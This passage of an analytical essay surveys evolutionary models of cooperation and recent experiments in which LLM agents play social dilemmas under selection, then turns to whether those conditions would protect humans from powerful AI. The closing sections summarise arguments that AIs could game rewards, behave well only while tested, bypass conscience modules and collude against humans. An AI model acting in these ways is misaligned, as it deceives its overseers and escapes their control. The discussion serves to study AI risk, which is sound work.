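| 200 | 40 | 64 | 80 | Fighting |
| 2,000 | 100 | 400 | 200 | Settling |

If the oil is worth 100 without trade, opening the country to a world price twice as high makes fighting better than settling. If the world price is half as high, there is less to fight over. At a very high price, each group has already put all its labour into arms and can't arm any further, while a fight would destroy much more oil. This is consistent with Garfinkel and Syropoulos's finding that settlement is most likely to be stable when world prices are very different from domestic prices without trade, which is also when a country gains most from trade.

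Both groups may fail to settle even when both would be better off if they did. In Garfinkel and Syropoulos' model, open conflict is always an equilibrium, and a longer future makes it more likely to be the only equilibrium. Some of the model's assumptions favour conflict: the damage from a fight lasts only one round, the loser never recovers enough to fight again, and a civil war doesn't interrupt the country's trade.

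Civil wars interrupt trade, and Martin, Mayer and Thoenig studied the consequences in a second paper in 2008. The prospect of losing access to foreign markets can deter a civil war. But foreign trade can also be insurance, because people can buy abroad what they can no longer buy from their enemies at home. Martin and colleagues found evidence of both effects and concluded that openness to trade may prevent the most destructive civil wars while making smaller ones more likely.

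## How the conditions combine, and who is left out

Repetition protects established cooperation but doesn't start it. In the running example, relatedness alone starts cooperation only among relatives as close as full siblings. If distant relatives also meet repeatedly, cooperation can both start and last.

### Distant relatives who keep meeting

Suppose a few tit-for-tat players appear in a large population of defectors. While they are rare, they almost never meet each other by chance, so r is roughly the probability that a tit-for-tat player's partner is another one. Two such partners cooperate for an expected 1/(1 − δ) rounds, and each gains b − c every time. With any other partner, a tit-for-tat player loses c in the first round and then stops helping. Defectors almost always meet each other and get nothing, so tit-for-tat spreads if

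r(b − c)/(1 − δ) > (1 − r)c.

In the running example with a δ of 0.9, the left side is 20r and the right side is 1 − r, so r only has to exceed 1/21, compared with 1/3 without repetition. The table shows how long relationships must last for tit-for-tat to start spreading among different kinds of relatives.

| Partners | r | δ must exceed | Expected rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-siblings | 1/4 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
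| First cousins | 1/8 | 0.71 | 3.5 |
| Second cousins | 1/32 | 0.94 | 15.5 |

Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton suggested in 1981 that reciprocity began among relatives and later spread to unrelated partners. Once tit-for-tat is common, it can persist without relatedness. Axelrod compared the process to a ratchet because defectors can't reverse it by starting among relatives, since they gain nothing by meeting each other.

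Even an r below the threshold reduces the share of the population that tit-for-tat players must make up to do better than defectors. With a δ of 0.9, that share is about 6% when partners are random and 3.3% when r is 0.02.

This calculation allows only two strategies. *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (van Veelen, García and colleagues, 2012) allows an unlimited number, including every strategy a finite-state machine could follow. With repetition alone, simulated populations kept swinging between cooperation and defection, and defection was considerably more common. The drift towards unconditional cooperation described earlier caused this by letting defectors in. Adding a small amount of assortment produced high levels of cooperation through conditional strategies.

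Assortment helps here because defectors also meet each other more often. Suppose everyone in a population is either a tit-for-tat player or an unconditional cooperator, and δ is again 0.9. With random partners, tit-for-tat players must make up at least 37% of the population to keep defectors out, but with an r of 0.1, 29% is enough.

Dividing a population into groups doesn't always help cooperation. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (Murase, Hilbe and Baek, 2022) points out that people are more likely to imitate members of cooperative groups, but that each group is a small population, and small populations favour players who try never to score less than their partners. Such players can prevent cooperative groups from forming, so grouping may reduce cooperation overall.

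### Why large groups are harder

A reciprocator may need dozens of other reciprocators in a large group, but only one in a pair. Schonmann and Boyd (2016) calculated the effect of this difference in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*. In their model, group members interact T times. Contingent cooperators cooperate the first time, then continue only if at least a fraction θ of the group cooperated in the previous interaction.

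Let L be what a cooperator loses per interaction when almost nobody else cooperates, and G what a cooperator gains per interaction when just enough others do. Let P be the chance that a rare cooperator belongs to a group with enough cooperators. Leaving out the effects of local crowding, contingent cooperation spreads if

P × T × G > (1 − P) × L.

This is the condition for pairs with P in place of r. If R is the average relatedness within groups, then

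P = (1 − θ)^(1/R − 1).

The last column of the table shows roughly how many interactions are necessary when L and G are equal.

| Relatedness (R) | Cooperators required (θ) | Chance of enough (P) | Interactions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 20% | 1 in 19 | 18 |
| 0.07 | 40% | 1 in 888 | 887 |
| 0.07 | 50% | 1 in 10,000 | 10,015 |
| 0.04 | 10% | 1 in 13 | 12 |
| 0.02 | 10% | 1 in 175 | 174 |

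When relatedness is low, contingent cooperation can start if cooperators need only a few others to cooperate, but it hardly ever starts if they need a majority.

In earlier models, relatedness quickly stopped mattering as groups grew, because the members of a group were independent draws. If each of the other 99 members of a group of 100 had a 7% chance of being a cooperator, a cooperator would have about a one in 20,000 chance of finding the 19 others needed to make up 20%. But relatives come in clusters, so if two members inherited a gene from the same ancestor, others in the group probably did too. This raises the chance to one in 19.

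Crowding can still prevent contingent cooperation from spreading, as it did in Taylor's model. If successful groups fill their land faster than their members move away, cooperators may not spread, however many times they interact.

A low threshold also leaves groups with many free riders, because cooperators tolerate them. Schonmann and Boyd give the example of American public radio, which a small share of listeners pay for. They think punishment is a more likely explanation of cooperation that includes nearly everyone, since a few punishers can make a whole group contribute. People who punish only when, say, a tenth of the group will join them could therefore begin to spread at low relatedness and still bring about almost universal cooperation. Their example is the Turkana, who have no formal institutions to compel anyone, yet virtually all the men take part in warfare.

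### Competition between groups

In these models people either cooperate or defect. Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, let people cooperate by degrees and found that repeated interaction then led to much less cooperation. Two players each receive one unit per round. The first gives any part of it to the second, who then gives back any part of their own unit, and each gift doubles in value. A strategy consists of an opening gift and a rule for responding to the partner's latest gift. Each simulated population had 40 groups of 24, and in every generation 8 or 16 members of each group moved to another group.

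Cooperation often spread under repetition alone, but it never lasted once players could use "ambiguous" strategies, which give more than a stingy partner gave and less than a generous one did. Suppose the established players give 0.8 to someone who gave nothing, rising steadily to 1 for someone who gave everything. Among themselves they give everything and, because gifts are doubled, end each round with 2. A newcomer whose gifts rise from 0.3 to 0.7 in the same way settles at giving an established player about 0.67 and receiving about 1.87, so the newcomer ends each round with about 2.2.

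If the established players gave only 0.2 to someone who gave nothing, the newcomer would get about 1.7 and fail. But players with the stricter rule and those with the lenient one behave identically among themselves, so a population can drift from one rule to the other without any change in behaviour. After ambiguous players have invaded, players who always return less than they received displace them, and cooperation collapses. Letting pairs interact 1,000 times instead of 100 made almost no difference.

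These results conflict with the more hopeful results of van Veelen and colleagues. When Efferson and colleagues cut migration almost to zero, which raises relatedness within groups, cooperation rose only slightly. A little relatedness may be enough to sustain cooperation when players must either help fully or not at all, but people can usually also give slightly less than they received. The 1/21 threshold may therefore be too low for many real relationships.

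Efferson and colleagues then added competition between groups, which is not on Vendrov's list. The competition could be war, a contest over resources or the spread of one group's culture at another's expense. The richer group was usually more likely to win, and the winners' descendants replaced the losers. When each pair met only once, competition sustained cooperation only if few people migrated, wealth strongly affected who won, and groups kept the gains from cooperation until they competed.

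Competition between groups and repeated interaction together produced cooperation in many settings where neither was enough alone, even in populations that started out entirely selfish. The groups didn't have to be very different, since only about 4–7% of the variation in strategies was between groups. Repetition makes a cooperative equilibrium possible, as the folk theorem shows, but doesn't favour it over other equilibria. Competition is one way to favour it, because it eliminates groups that drift away from cooperation.

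But players evolved to cooperate only with members of their own group. They gave fellow members large opening gifts and responded to members' gifts with larger ones. They gave outsiders little at first and returned less than they received.

Efferson and colleagues found the same pattern among the Ngenika and the Perepka, two farming peoples in the highlands of Papua New Guinea. The two groups lived about 30 km apart, and nobody remembered any hostilities between them. About 140 people played the game once, with five kina each, roughly half of a good day's wage for a casual labourer. Players knew only which group their partner came from. Second players decided in advance how to respond to every possible gift. First players gave more to their own people than to outsiders. On average, second players tended to return more than they received from their own people and less than they received from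 outsiders.

Only the model with both repetition and competition reliably predicted this behaviour. But a single experiment with two peoples can't show how human preferences evolved. The players might have learned during their own lives that neighbours return favours more reliably than strangers do.

### When cooperation serves war

Members of a group may also cooperate to fight other groups. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) model people who are either altruistic or selfish, and either tolerant of outsiders or hostile to them ("parochial"). Altruists contribute to a good that their group shares. Tolerant people gain from peaceful dealings with tolerant outsiders. Only parochial altruists fight, because fighters risk death for the group. An individual could expect more offspring by being selfish and tolerant, even after allowing for the greater risk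 that the group would lose a war.

In each generation, every group meets one other group. Suppose parochial altruists make up 30% of one group and 10% of the other, and everyone else is tolerant. By the model's formulas, the meeting has a 37% chance of turning hostile, and a hostile meeting has a 20% chance of leading to war. A war kills 14% of the fighters in both groups. If the group with more fighters wins, half of the losing group's survivors also die, and the winners' offspring take over the losers' land.

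Choi and Bowles simulated 20 groups of 26 adults under conditions meant to resemble those of early hunter-gatherers. Over very long periods, the population was usually made up mostly of either parochial altruists, who made sacrifices for their own group and were hostile to others, or tolerant, selfish people. It switched between these two states rarely and abruptly. Neither altruism nor hostility could survive without the other, because altruists needed wars to give their groups an advantage, and hostile groups needed altruists to win wars. Altruists who lived peacefully with other groups were never common for long.

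In the warlike state, 3.6% of the population died in war in each generation, less than a third of what Choi and Bowles infer from archaeological and ethnographic evidence. Wars were also less frequent when almost everyone was a parochial altruist, because every group was then ready to fight and groups avoided opponents of similar strength.

By design, the model leaves out emigration from successful groups, which is another way altruism can spread. It shows that war could have favoured altruism, but can't show that altruism required war. The evidence that altruism and hostility to outsiders go together in real societies is mixed, according to *The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism*.

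Outsiders can lose out even if nobody is hostile to them. People belong to several groups at once, and concern for their reputation in a smaller group can undermine cooperation in a larger one, as Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024) show in *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation*. For example, officials who give jobs to unqualified cousins may gain more respect from their relatives than they lose from the public.

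A reader of Vendrov's essay raised the general problem in a comment, which was that entities may cooperate with their own kind in order to defect against others, including others who are good cooperators themselves. The reader's examples were a military defecting against humanity, humans against their cows and chickens, and an advanced AI system against humanity. The reader still expected broad cooperation to win in the long run because it is more efficient, but thought narrower alliances could do severe damage first. In Choi and Bowles's model, broad cooperation never wins, although the groups in it cannot make agreements or join together.

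Another reader doubted that cooperators had ever arisen except as parts of a larger competitor. Cells, tribes and colonies became cooperative internally while competing fiercely with outsiders. Vendrov replied with the example of symbiosis, but hosts often keep their symbiotic partners helpful by controlling what the partners need to reproduce.

### What the biomass figures show

The same objection applies to Vendrov's main evidence that the world selects for cooperation. Vendrov used biomass as a rough measure of power and argued that, after allowing for size and speed, the two outstanding successes are humans and social insects, both unusually cooperative.

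The best recent estimates only partly agree with the figures in the essay. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo published a census of all life in 2018. In 2023, two teams that included Milo published more detailed estimates for mammals and for land arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and mites.

| Vendrov's figure | Recent estimates |
|---|---|
| Plants, bacteria and fungi make up more than 99% of biomass | About 97%; animals make up about 0.4% |
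| Humans make up about half of large-animal biomass, and livestock most of the rest | Of all mammals, humans make up about 36%, domesticated mammals 58% and wild mammals 6% |
| Social insects make up most insect biomass | Ants and termites make up about a third of land-arthropod biomass |

The differences in the first row hardly matter. In the second row, livestock and other domesticated mammals together weigh over 50% more than people. The comparison also leaves out fish, which weigh more than ten times as much as humanity.

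Vendrov may still be right about insects, because the total for arthropods includes many animals that aren't insects. But that total could be from 100 to 500 million tonnes of dry mass, so the share is very uncertain. Termites also seem to weigh about four times as much as ants. The older claim that social insects outweigh all others is probably based in good part on surveys of Brazilian rainforest, where ants and termites are especially abundant.

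The larger problem is that even more accurate biomass figures wouldn't show why a species succeeded. Humans both plan and cooperate, so their success can't show which ability mattered more. Ants and termites are better evidence for Vendrov because they do little or no planning. But Antarctic krill, a single species of small crustacean, weigh nearly as much as humanity. Although they gather in huge swarms, they don't divide labour or raise each other's young.

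Biomass also doesn't show whether growth benefited others or came at their expense. According to the 2018 census, wild mammals now weigh about a sixth of what they did before humans began to wipe out large animals. The total mass of all mammals has roughly quadrupled, so people and livestock gained far more than wild mammals lost. But humans have also roughly halved the mass of the world's plants, largely by clearing land for crops and grazing.

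By Vendrov's definitions, humans have been cooperators towards one another, at least sometimes, and power-seekers towards mammoths and whales. Argentine ants are similar. Ants from different nests in the same supercolony mix freely, but they fight neighbouring supercolonies and have displaced native ants in much of coastal California. The biomass of both species is evidence that cooperation inside a group is a powerful advantage, including in conflicts with outsiders.

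Livestock have multiplied through their relationship with a stronger species, so they might seem to be an exception. Domestic poultry now outweigh all wild birds by more than two to one. By Vendrov's measure, chickens are a great success, but the measure doesn't include how they live or how soon people kill them.

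## What selection does to populations of AI agents

Experiments with AI agents can show more directly than biomass figures why one type succeeds, because researchers can record every encounter and rerun the same selection. Most of the recent experiments use LLM agents, large language models that choose actions in a game or task.

If a group of agents cooperates in half of its moves at first and in 80% of them later, selection may be the cause, with users dropping the agents that earned little and copying those that earned more. But the same agents may have learned within the game, by responding to the record of earlier rounds. Agents also have dispositions from their training, which show most clearly in the first move, before they know anything about their partners. Vendrov's claim is about selection, so an experiment supports it only if some agents become more common because they do better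 than others.

### Six models and four dilemmas

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, had LLM agents play four dilemmas and then applied selection to the results. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, which counted as two models because it played both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points and ran each combination of models three times. The dilemmas were:

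- a prisoner's dilemma with the same incentives as the donation game when b = 2 and c = 1;
- a public goods game in which three players' contributions grow by half before the players share them equally;
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 5 and both get the lower one, but if the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gains 2 points and the other loses 2;
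- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

In the traveller's dilemma, both players would do well by naming 5, but each does better by naming one less than the other, so they undercut each other until both name 2.

In the repeated version, the models knew that each round had an 80% chance of leading to another (δ = 0.8), and they saw what had happened in the last three rounds. If players use grim, this δ is high enough to sustain cooperation in all four games. The trust game needs the highest δ, 0.625. In other versions, players met new partners every round and could see those partners' recent histories. For comparison, some versions let players hand their decisions to a mediator or agree on payments by contract.

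To simulate selection, Tewolde and colleagues applied the replicator dynamics to the six models, which all started equally common. The table shows average welfare on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

| Version of the games | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Played once | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated with the same partners | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Changing partners, with their histories | 0.32 | not tested |
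| Changing partners, with their past partners' histories too | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

When the models played only once, nearly all of them defected nearly all the time. GPT-4o, the oldest model, was the exception. It cooperated about half the time in three of the four games, but it earned the least and selection removed it.

In the repeated games, the welfare of 0.59 before selection reflects the models' training and what they learned from the record of recent rounds. Only the rise to 0.99 is due to selection. The rise was largest in the public goods game, where welfare went from 0.33 to 0.99, and in the traveller's dilemma, where it went from 0.36 to 1. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of these two games. Because of these defections, they earned only 1.2 to 1.3 per round in the public goods game after selection,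 while Claude and both versions of Gemini earned about 1.5, the full reward for cooperation.

This is strong evidence that cooperation can spread when the starting mix favours it, as this one strongly did. By the formula for grim, when δ is 0.8, reciprocators in this prisoner's dilemma need to make up only a quarter of the population to do better than defectors, and at least half of the models could sustain cooperation from the start. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether cooperation could spread if it started out rare.

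It also can't show whether cooperation would last, because selection acted only among six fixed models and no new strategies could appear. In the simulations described earlier, cooperation often collapsed after new strategies appeared, such as cooperating unconditionally or returning slightly less than one received.

The models' cooperation barely changed with the length of the future. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, welfare before selection was 0.86 at δ = 0.7, 0.77 at δ = 0.8 and 0.84 at δ = 0.9. All three values of δ were above both the game's basic threshold of 0.5 and the stricter one of about 0.67, so these results don't show that the models would still cooperate if the future were much shorter. People, though, cooperate more as δ rises even above these thresholds, at least once they have some experience.

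### When partners change

Repetition led to much more cooperation when players kept the same partner than when they changed partners and could see each other's reputations. Players who changed partners tended to defect 80% to 100% of the time against someone who had defected in the previous round. Surprisingly, they also cooperated less with someone who had just cooperated than with someone who had no history.

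Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few defectors could undermine cooperation for everyone under these conditions. If A defects against B, and B then defects against A's next victim by mistake or out of caution, B also gets a bad record and other players defect against B. The models cooperated less when they knew whom a player had defected against, although this information should in theory help them distinguish justified retaliation from exploitation.

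A longer future also seemed to reduce welfare, the opposite of what theory predicts. In the prisoner's dilemma with partners' histories, welfare fell from 0.54 when δ was 0.7 to 0.32 when it was 0.9. All these results concern trained dispositions and learning within the game. Selection might have raised cooperation in these games, as it did with fixed partners, but nobody has tested this.

### Aggressive instructions and mistakes

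Every model in those games had the same instructions, but real users can tell their agents to be kind or ruthless. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a prisoner's dilemma of 1,000 rounds, and to turn each strategy into code. Each model worked from three styles of prompt. In populations of 12 agents, successful agents then replaced others until all 12 had the same attitude.

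Without selection, an attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share of the population. The table compares this baseline with the range of results across the 12 combinations of model and prompt, with 500 runs of each. "Mistakes" means one move in ten came out as its opposite.

| Starting population | Aggressive takeovers expected without selection | Actual, no mistakes | Actual, with mistakes |
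|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of each attitude | 33% | 2–27% | 14–40% |
| Eight aggressive agents out of 12 | 67% | 12–65% | 52–77% |

When agents made no mistakes, selection worked against aggression in every case, though sometimes only slightly. When the attitudes started in equal numbers, the cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations and the neutral attitude in the other two. The difference between the two matters little, because neutral strategies cooperated nearly as much as cooperative ones in most cases, and chance must often have decided which of them took over.

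Mistakes removed much of this protection. When most agents were aggressive and mistakes were possible, aggression took over about as often as it would have by chance. This fits the theory of repeated games, in which a single accidental defection can start a long series of retaliations.

Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its own strategies also made the aggressive ones more successful. Claude's aggressive strategies earned about 61% as much as its cooperative ones before rewriting and 91% as much afterwards. Aggressive takeovers rose from 2% to 23% when the two attitudes started equally common, and from 12% to 59% when aggressive agents started in the majority. Much of cooperation's advantage under selection therefore came from how badly the model had written its aggressive strategies, which depends on training and prompting.

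Each model had coded its own strategies, so differences between models could have reflected their programming skill. In *Not a Monolith* (2026), Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the experiment with four Chinese models and had GPT-5.4 Mini write all the code. With the simplest prompt and no mistakes, aggression took over in 1% of runs for Qwen3-Max and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The four Chinese models averaged 5%, the same as the four Western ones, so laboratories differed more than the two groups did. The same selection process can therefore produce different results depending on which company trained the agents.

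### Large anonymous groups

The most discouraging results come from much larger groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each chose Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini and told it to be either selfish or "collective" (concerned with the group). For each game, each model wrote 512 selfish strategies and 512 collective ones, again as code.

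Agents played in groups of 4 or 64 for 20 rounds. They could see how many others had cooperated in the previous round, but not who. After playing, each user compared results with one other user and was more likely to copy that user's choice of model and attitude if it had earned more. A few users switched at random. This continued for 2,000 generations.

The agents played three games. In the public goods game, contributions double before the players share them. In the collective risk game, everyone gets 2 points in any round where at least half the group gives up 1. In the third game, players harvest a shared resource, and a single round in which everyone harvests intensively can destroy it permanently. The table shows the average results of the last 100 generations. Welfare is measured on a scale from the lowest possible total to the highest.

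| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Random switching alone would leave about half of the users with collective agents. Selection raised that share only in small groups that harvested a shared resource, and in groups of 64 it cut the share to a fifth or less. The 23% welfare in the collective risk game is no better than the roughly 24% that universal defection would score. Universal defection scores above zero because zero on this scale is the welfare of a group that falls one contributor short, where many players give something up and nobody benefits.

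Group size matters partly because it changes the return on contributing. A player who contributes 1 to the public good gets back half of it in a group of 4, but only about 3% in a group of 64. Chance also helps small groups. If half of all users choose collective agents, about one in 16 groups of 4 will consist entirely of them, while a group of 64 almost never will. Groups made up entirely of collective agents do well enough to attract imitators. Players also can't withhold help from defectors alone if they can't tell who defected.

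Selection sometimes favoured the agents that were worst for the group. In large public goods games, 65% of users ended up with selfish GPT agents. When these agents played mostly among themselves, their welfare was close to the lowest possible. Selfish Gemini agents did much better together because they were more willing to cooperate at the start, but only 16% of users ended up with them. Training shapes how a model interprets "selfish", and here selection favoured the harsher interpretation.

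Willis and colleagues used small models with little reasoning, and the models' users cared only about payoffs. They found that stronger imitation generally reduced the share of collective users further, while having each agent play more games per generation made little difference. Their results are compatible with those of Tewolde and colleagues, whose games had at most three players, who could see what each of the others had done. Together, the studies suggest that selection can favour reciprocity among a few identifiable partners and selfishness in a large anonymous crowd.

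Users could avoid such competition by sharing an agent. An agent that acts for both players in the donation game has no reason to let one exploit the other. It counts both b and c, so it does best by cooperating whenever b is larger than c.

### Agents that play with copies of themselves

If a company uses one model for many tasks, its agents may deal mostly with copies of themselves. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this with five models from different companies: Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and can add 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool holds less than 120 units at the end, then with some probability a catastrophe destroys everything the players have kept.

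Contributing makes sense for the group only if this probability is above one half. But in groups of six copies of the same model, four of the five models contributed about a sixth of the target at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five contributed even when there was no risk and contributing could only lose them money. When researchers asked them separately, several models correctly worked out which choice would earn more, but they kept contributing the same amount.

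The models seem to bring this behaviour from training and learn little during the game. Replacing the original instruction that the group "must" reach the target with more neutral wording didn't change the pattern. Most models contributed less at zero risk when told that only their own earnings mattered. None consistently found the most profitable response to partners who followed a fixed rule. Two copies of a model may therefore cooperate without either reasoning that the other will do the same, and such cooperation can fail when the partners change. In mixed groups, one agent that gave too little in the last round could make the whole group miss its target.

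Huynh and colleagues then applied selection and found that its effect depended on population size. When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured the model that contributed least. When 30 agents formed random groups of six, it favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share, provided the risk was moderate or high.

For example, suppose five players contribute 20 each and the sixth contributes only 10, so the pool falls short. If the risk of losing what they kept is 90%, the five expect to end up with 2 units each and the sixth with 3. The sixth does badly but still earns more than the rest of the group, so in a population of six, the others copy it. In a larger population, players in groups that met their target would have 20 units each, and the low contributor would look much less worth copying. Small groups are good for cooperation, but they work best within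 a large population. Stewart and Plotkin's simulations of extortion and generosity also suggested that larger populations favour cooperation.

A model's belief that it is facing a copy can also change what it does. In 2025, Olivia Long and Carter Teplica had four models play a repeated public goods game and told them either that they were playing "another AI agent" or that they were playing themselves. Telling the models they were playing themselves significantly changed how much they cooperated, raising cooperation in some settings and lowering it in others. Similarity alone evidently doesn't give these models a reason to cooperate. As in the work on similarity-based cooperation, they would also have to expect their choice to be correlated with the copy's.

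### Punishment and scarcity

Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes ran one of the first selection experiments with LLM agents in 2024. Their agents could give resources to one another, and each gift was worth more to the recipient than to the giver. The more successful half of each generation survived, and new agents wrote strategies after reading those of the survivors. Over ten generations, gifts increased among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, did not reliably increase among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, and decreased among GPT-4o agents.

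When agents could also spend some of their own resources to reduce others', the Claude agents earned even more, while agents based on the other two models did not use the option well. Punishment helped the agents that were already cooperating, as the theory of tipping points would suggest. But the effects of selection and training are hard to separate in this experiment, because the three models started with different dispositions and each evolved separately.

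David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues studied punishment without selection in 2025. In their public goods game, agents chose whether to join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other. Some models sustained a high level of cooperation, while OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, sustained much less. Reasoning may not have been the main cause of this difference, because the newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected in one-shot games whether or not they reasoned.

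Scarcity may also affect whether agents cooperate. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), Pasichnyk placed 16 agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a grid where they could gather food, trade and attack each other. Each agent had to eat a fixed amount of food per turn or die. The agents made 11 or 12 trades when that amount was 2 units, 29 when it was 5 and 8 when it was 7. Pasichnyk concluded that cooperation peaks when resources are moderately scarce.

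The evidence for this peak is weak, because most of the results come from a single run. The drop at the end is also largely due to early deaths, which ended the harshest game after 20 turns instead of 60. Agents in that game still made 0.4 trades per turn, compared with 0.48 at the peak and about 0.2 when food was plentiful. Dead agents had no successors in these games, so the behaviour reflects the model's training and its response to the situation, and can't show what scarcity would select for.

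### Telling selection from drift

A trait can become more common over many generations without being selected for. Chance can change a small population, and copying can introduce a bias. In Vallinder and Hughes's study, for example, new agents wrote their own strategies. If a model tends to make strategies more generous when it rewrites them, generosity would increase even if the survivors were picked at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that they couldn't rule this out.

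Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, compared selection for profit with random replacement. Their 20 agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, the agents solved an arithmetic problem and received 100 units for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, they were fined 500 units for a wrong answer. In another, they paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, with instructions that Claude produced by rewriting those of a profitable agent. In the control, the researchers replaced two randomly chosen agents each round with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents.

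| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the control, which had no selection, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points, about half of the 57-point rise in the market that punished mistakes. With only ten runs, the increase in the control was not statistically significant, but without a control, the whole 57-point rise could have looked like the effect of selection. Selection did have an effect, because one market still ended significantly more accurate than the control and the other significantly less. Learning can't explain this effect, because the agents had no memory and never found out how the market paid them.

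The calculations of Tewolde and colleagues avoid this problem because the replicator dynamics copy each model exactly and involve no randomness. Willis and colleagues avoid most of it because their random changes favoured neither attitude.

The arithmetic market, which didn't involve cooperation, shows that selection can change a trait the market doesn't reward. The second market charged only for tokens, and accuracy collapsed because agents that wrote less also reasoned less. By the end, some had instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". A market that selects for agents that use few tokens could make them less cooperative in the same way, if cooperating takes a lot of reasoning. Cooperating apparently doesn't take much reasoning in the simple games that Tewolde and colleagues used, since Gemini did about as well without reasoning as with it.

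## Whether the conditions would protect humans dealing with powerful AI

The agents in these experiments had broadly similar abilities and could do the same things for one another. Humans dealing with much more capable AI systems would have less to offer and less power to retaliate, so the conditions that make AI agents cooperate with each other might give people no protection.

### Hendrycks's argument

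In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects selection to favour AI systems that pursue their own interests with little regard for humans. Companies and armed forces that hand more decisions to AI will tend to beat those that hold back. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes do better, and competitors will copy it. Even if some developers build altruistic systems, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. Hendrycks also argues that most of the mechanisms that produce cooperation in nature would help AIs cooperate with each other but not with people.

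Reciprocity lasts only while both sides have something to offer. An AI about as capable as a person might gain by exchanging favours with people, but Hendrycks thinks a far more capable one would gain little from it, just as people rarely exchange favours with ravens. Hauser and colleagues found the same limit in unequal public goods games, where the richer player defects if the poorer one can return too little.

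Kinship would lead AIs to favour other AIs over people. Hendrycks points out that people are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that nobody would want AIs to treat people as people treat cows. Relatedness in Hamilton's rule isn't overall resemblance, but the conclusion still holds, because a copy of a helpful AI carries whatever made that AI helpful, which a person doesn't carry.

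Competition between groups could make matters worse. A group that includes humans will lose to a group made up only of AIs, unless the humans add something. Hendrycks expects AIs to see each other as members of the same group, and compares them to chimpanzees, which help members of their own troop and attack other troops. This is less certain, because groups need not divide humans from AIs. People in rival companies and states already work with AI systems, and competition could make each side's people and AIs cooperate more closely. But that cooperation too would last only while the people were useful or could decide who belonged to the group.

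### Three exceptions

Hendrycks thinks that incentives, consciences and coalitions are more promising, though none is reliable alone.

Developers create incentives when they reward good behaviour in training. This resembles the soybean's control over its bacteria, since humans still decide which systems to copy and run. But the plant responds to the nitrogen it actually receives, while a developer may see only how a system behaves in tests. Hendrycks describes an AI that learned to score points in a boat-racing game by circling through the same three targets, crashing into other boats and never finishing the race. A more capable system might behave well until its developers release it, much as Volkswagen's cars lowered their emissions when they detected a test.

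An artificial conscience is a separate module that checks the actions an AI is considering and blocks unacceptable ones. It could restrain a system that nobody is watching. But a system with fewer restraints may do better in competition, so selection would tend to favour systems in which the module is weaker or can be bypassed.

The third exception is a coalition of AIs that restrains any member trying to dominate the rest. Hendrycks calls this an "AI Leviathan" and bases it on Boehm's reverse dominance hierarchy. It fails if one AI is stronger than all the others combined, and it would be disastrous if the members colluded against humans. To prevent that, the coalition would have to keep needing people. Hendrycks suggests designing AIs so that they can't work properly unless humans are doing well, but thinks selection might eventually remove this artificial dependence.

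### Millidge's more hopeful view

In a December 2025 talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that AIs under competitive pressure might develop values similar to those of humans. Many people fear that if trillions of AIs compete for resources, they will lose every value except the drive to expand. Millidge replies that human kindness itself came out of fierce competition, because people who cooperated were stronger than people who fought alone. He says that anger evolved to punish defectors, and that envy helped to stop anyone from becoming too powerful.

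Millidge expects this only under certain conditions:

- many agents have roughly equal power;
- they can gain by dealing with each other;
- defection and deception are possible, so that agents need values that guard against them;
- agents remember each other's behaviour and have reputations;
- they can communicate well;
- they can't calculate the best moment to defect in every case, so they rely on general rules such as "don't steal".

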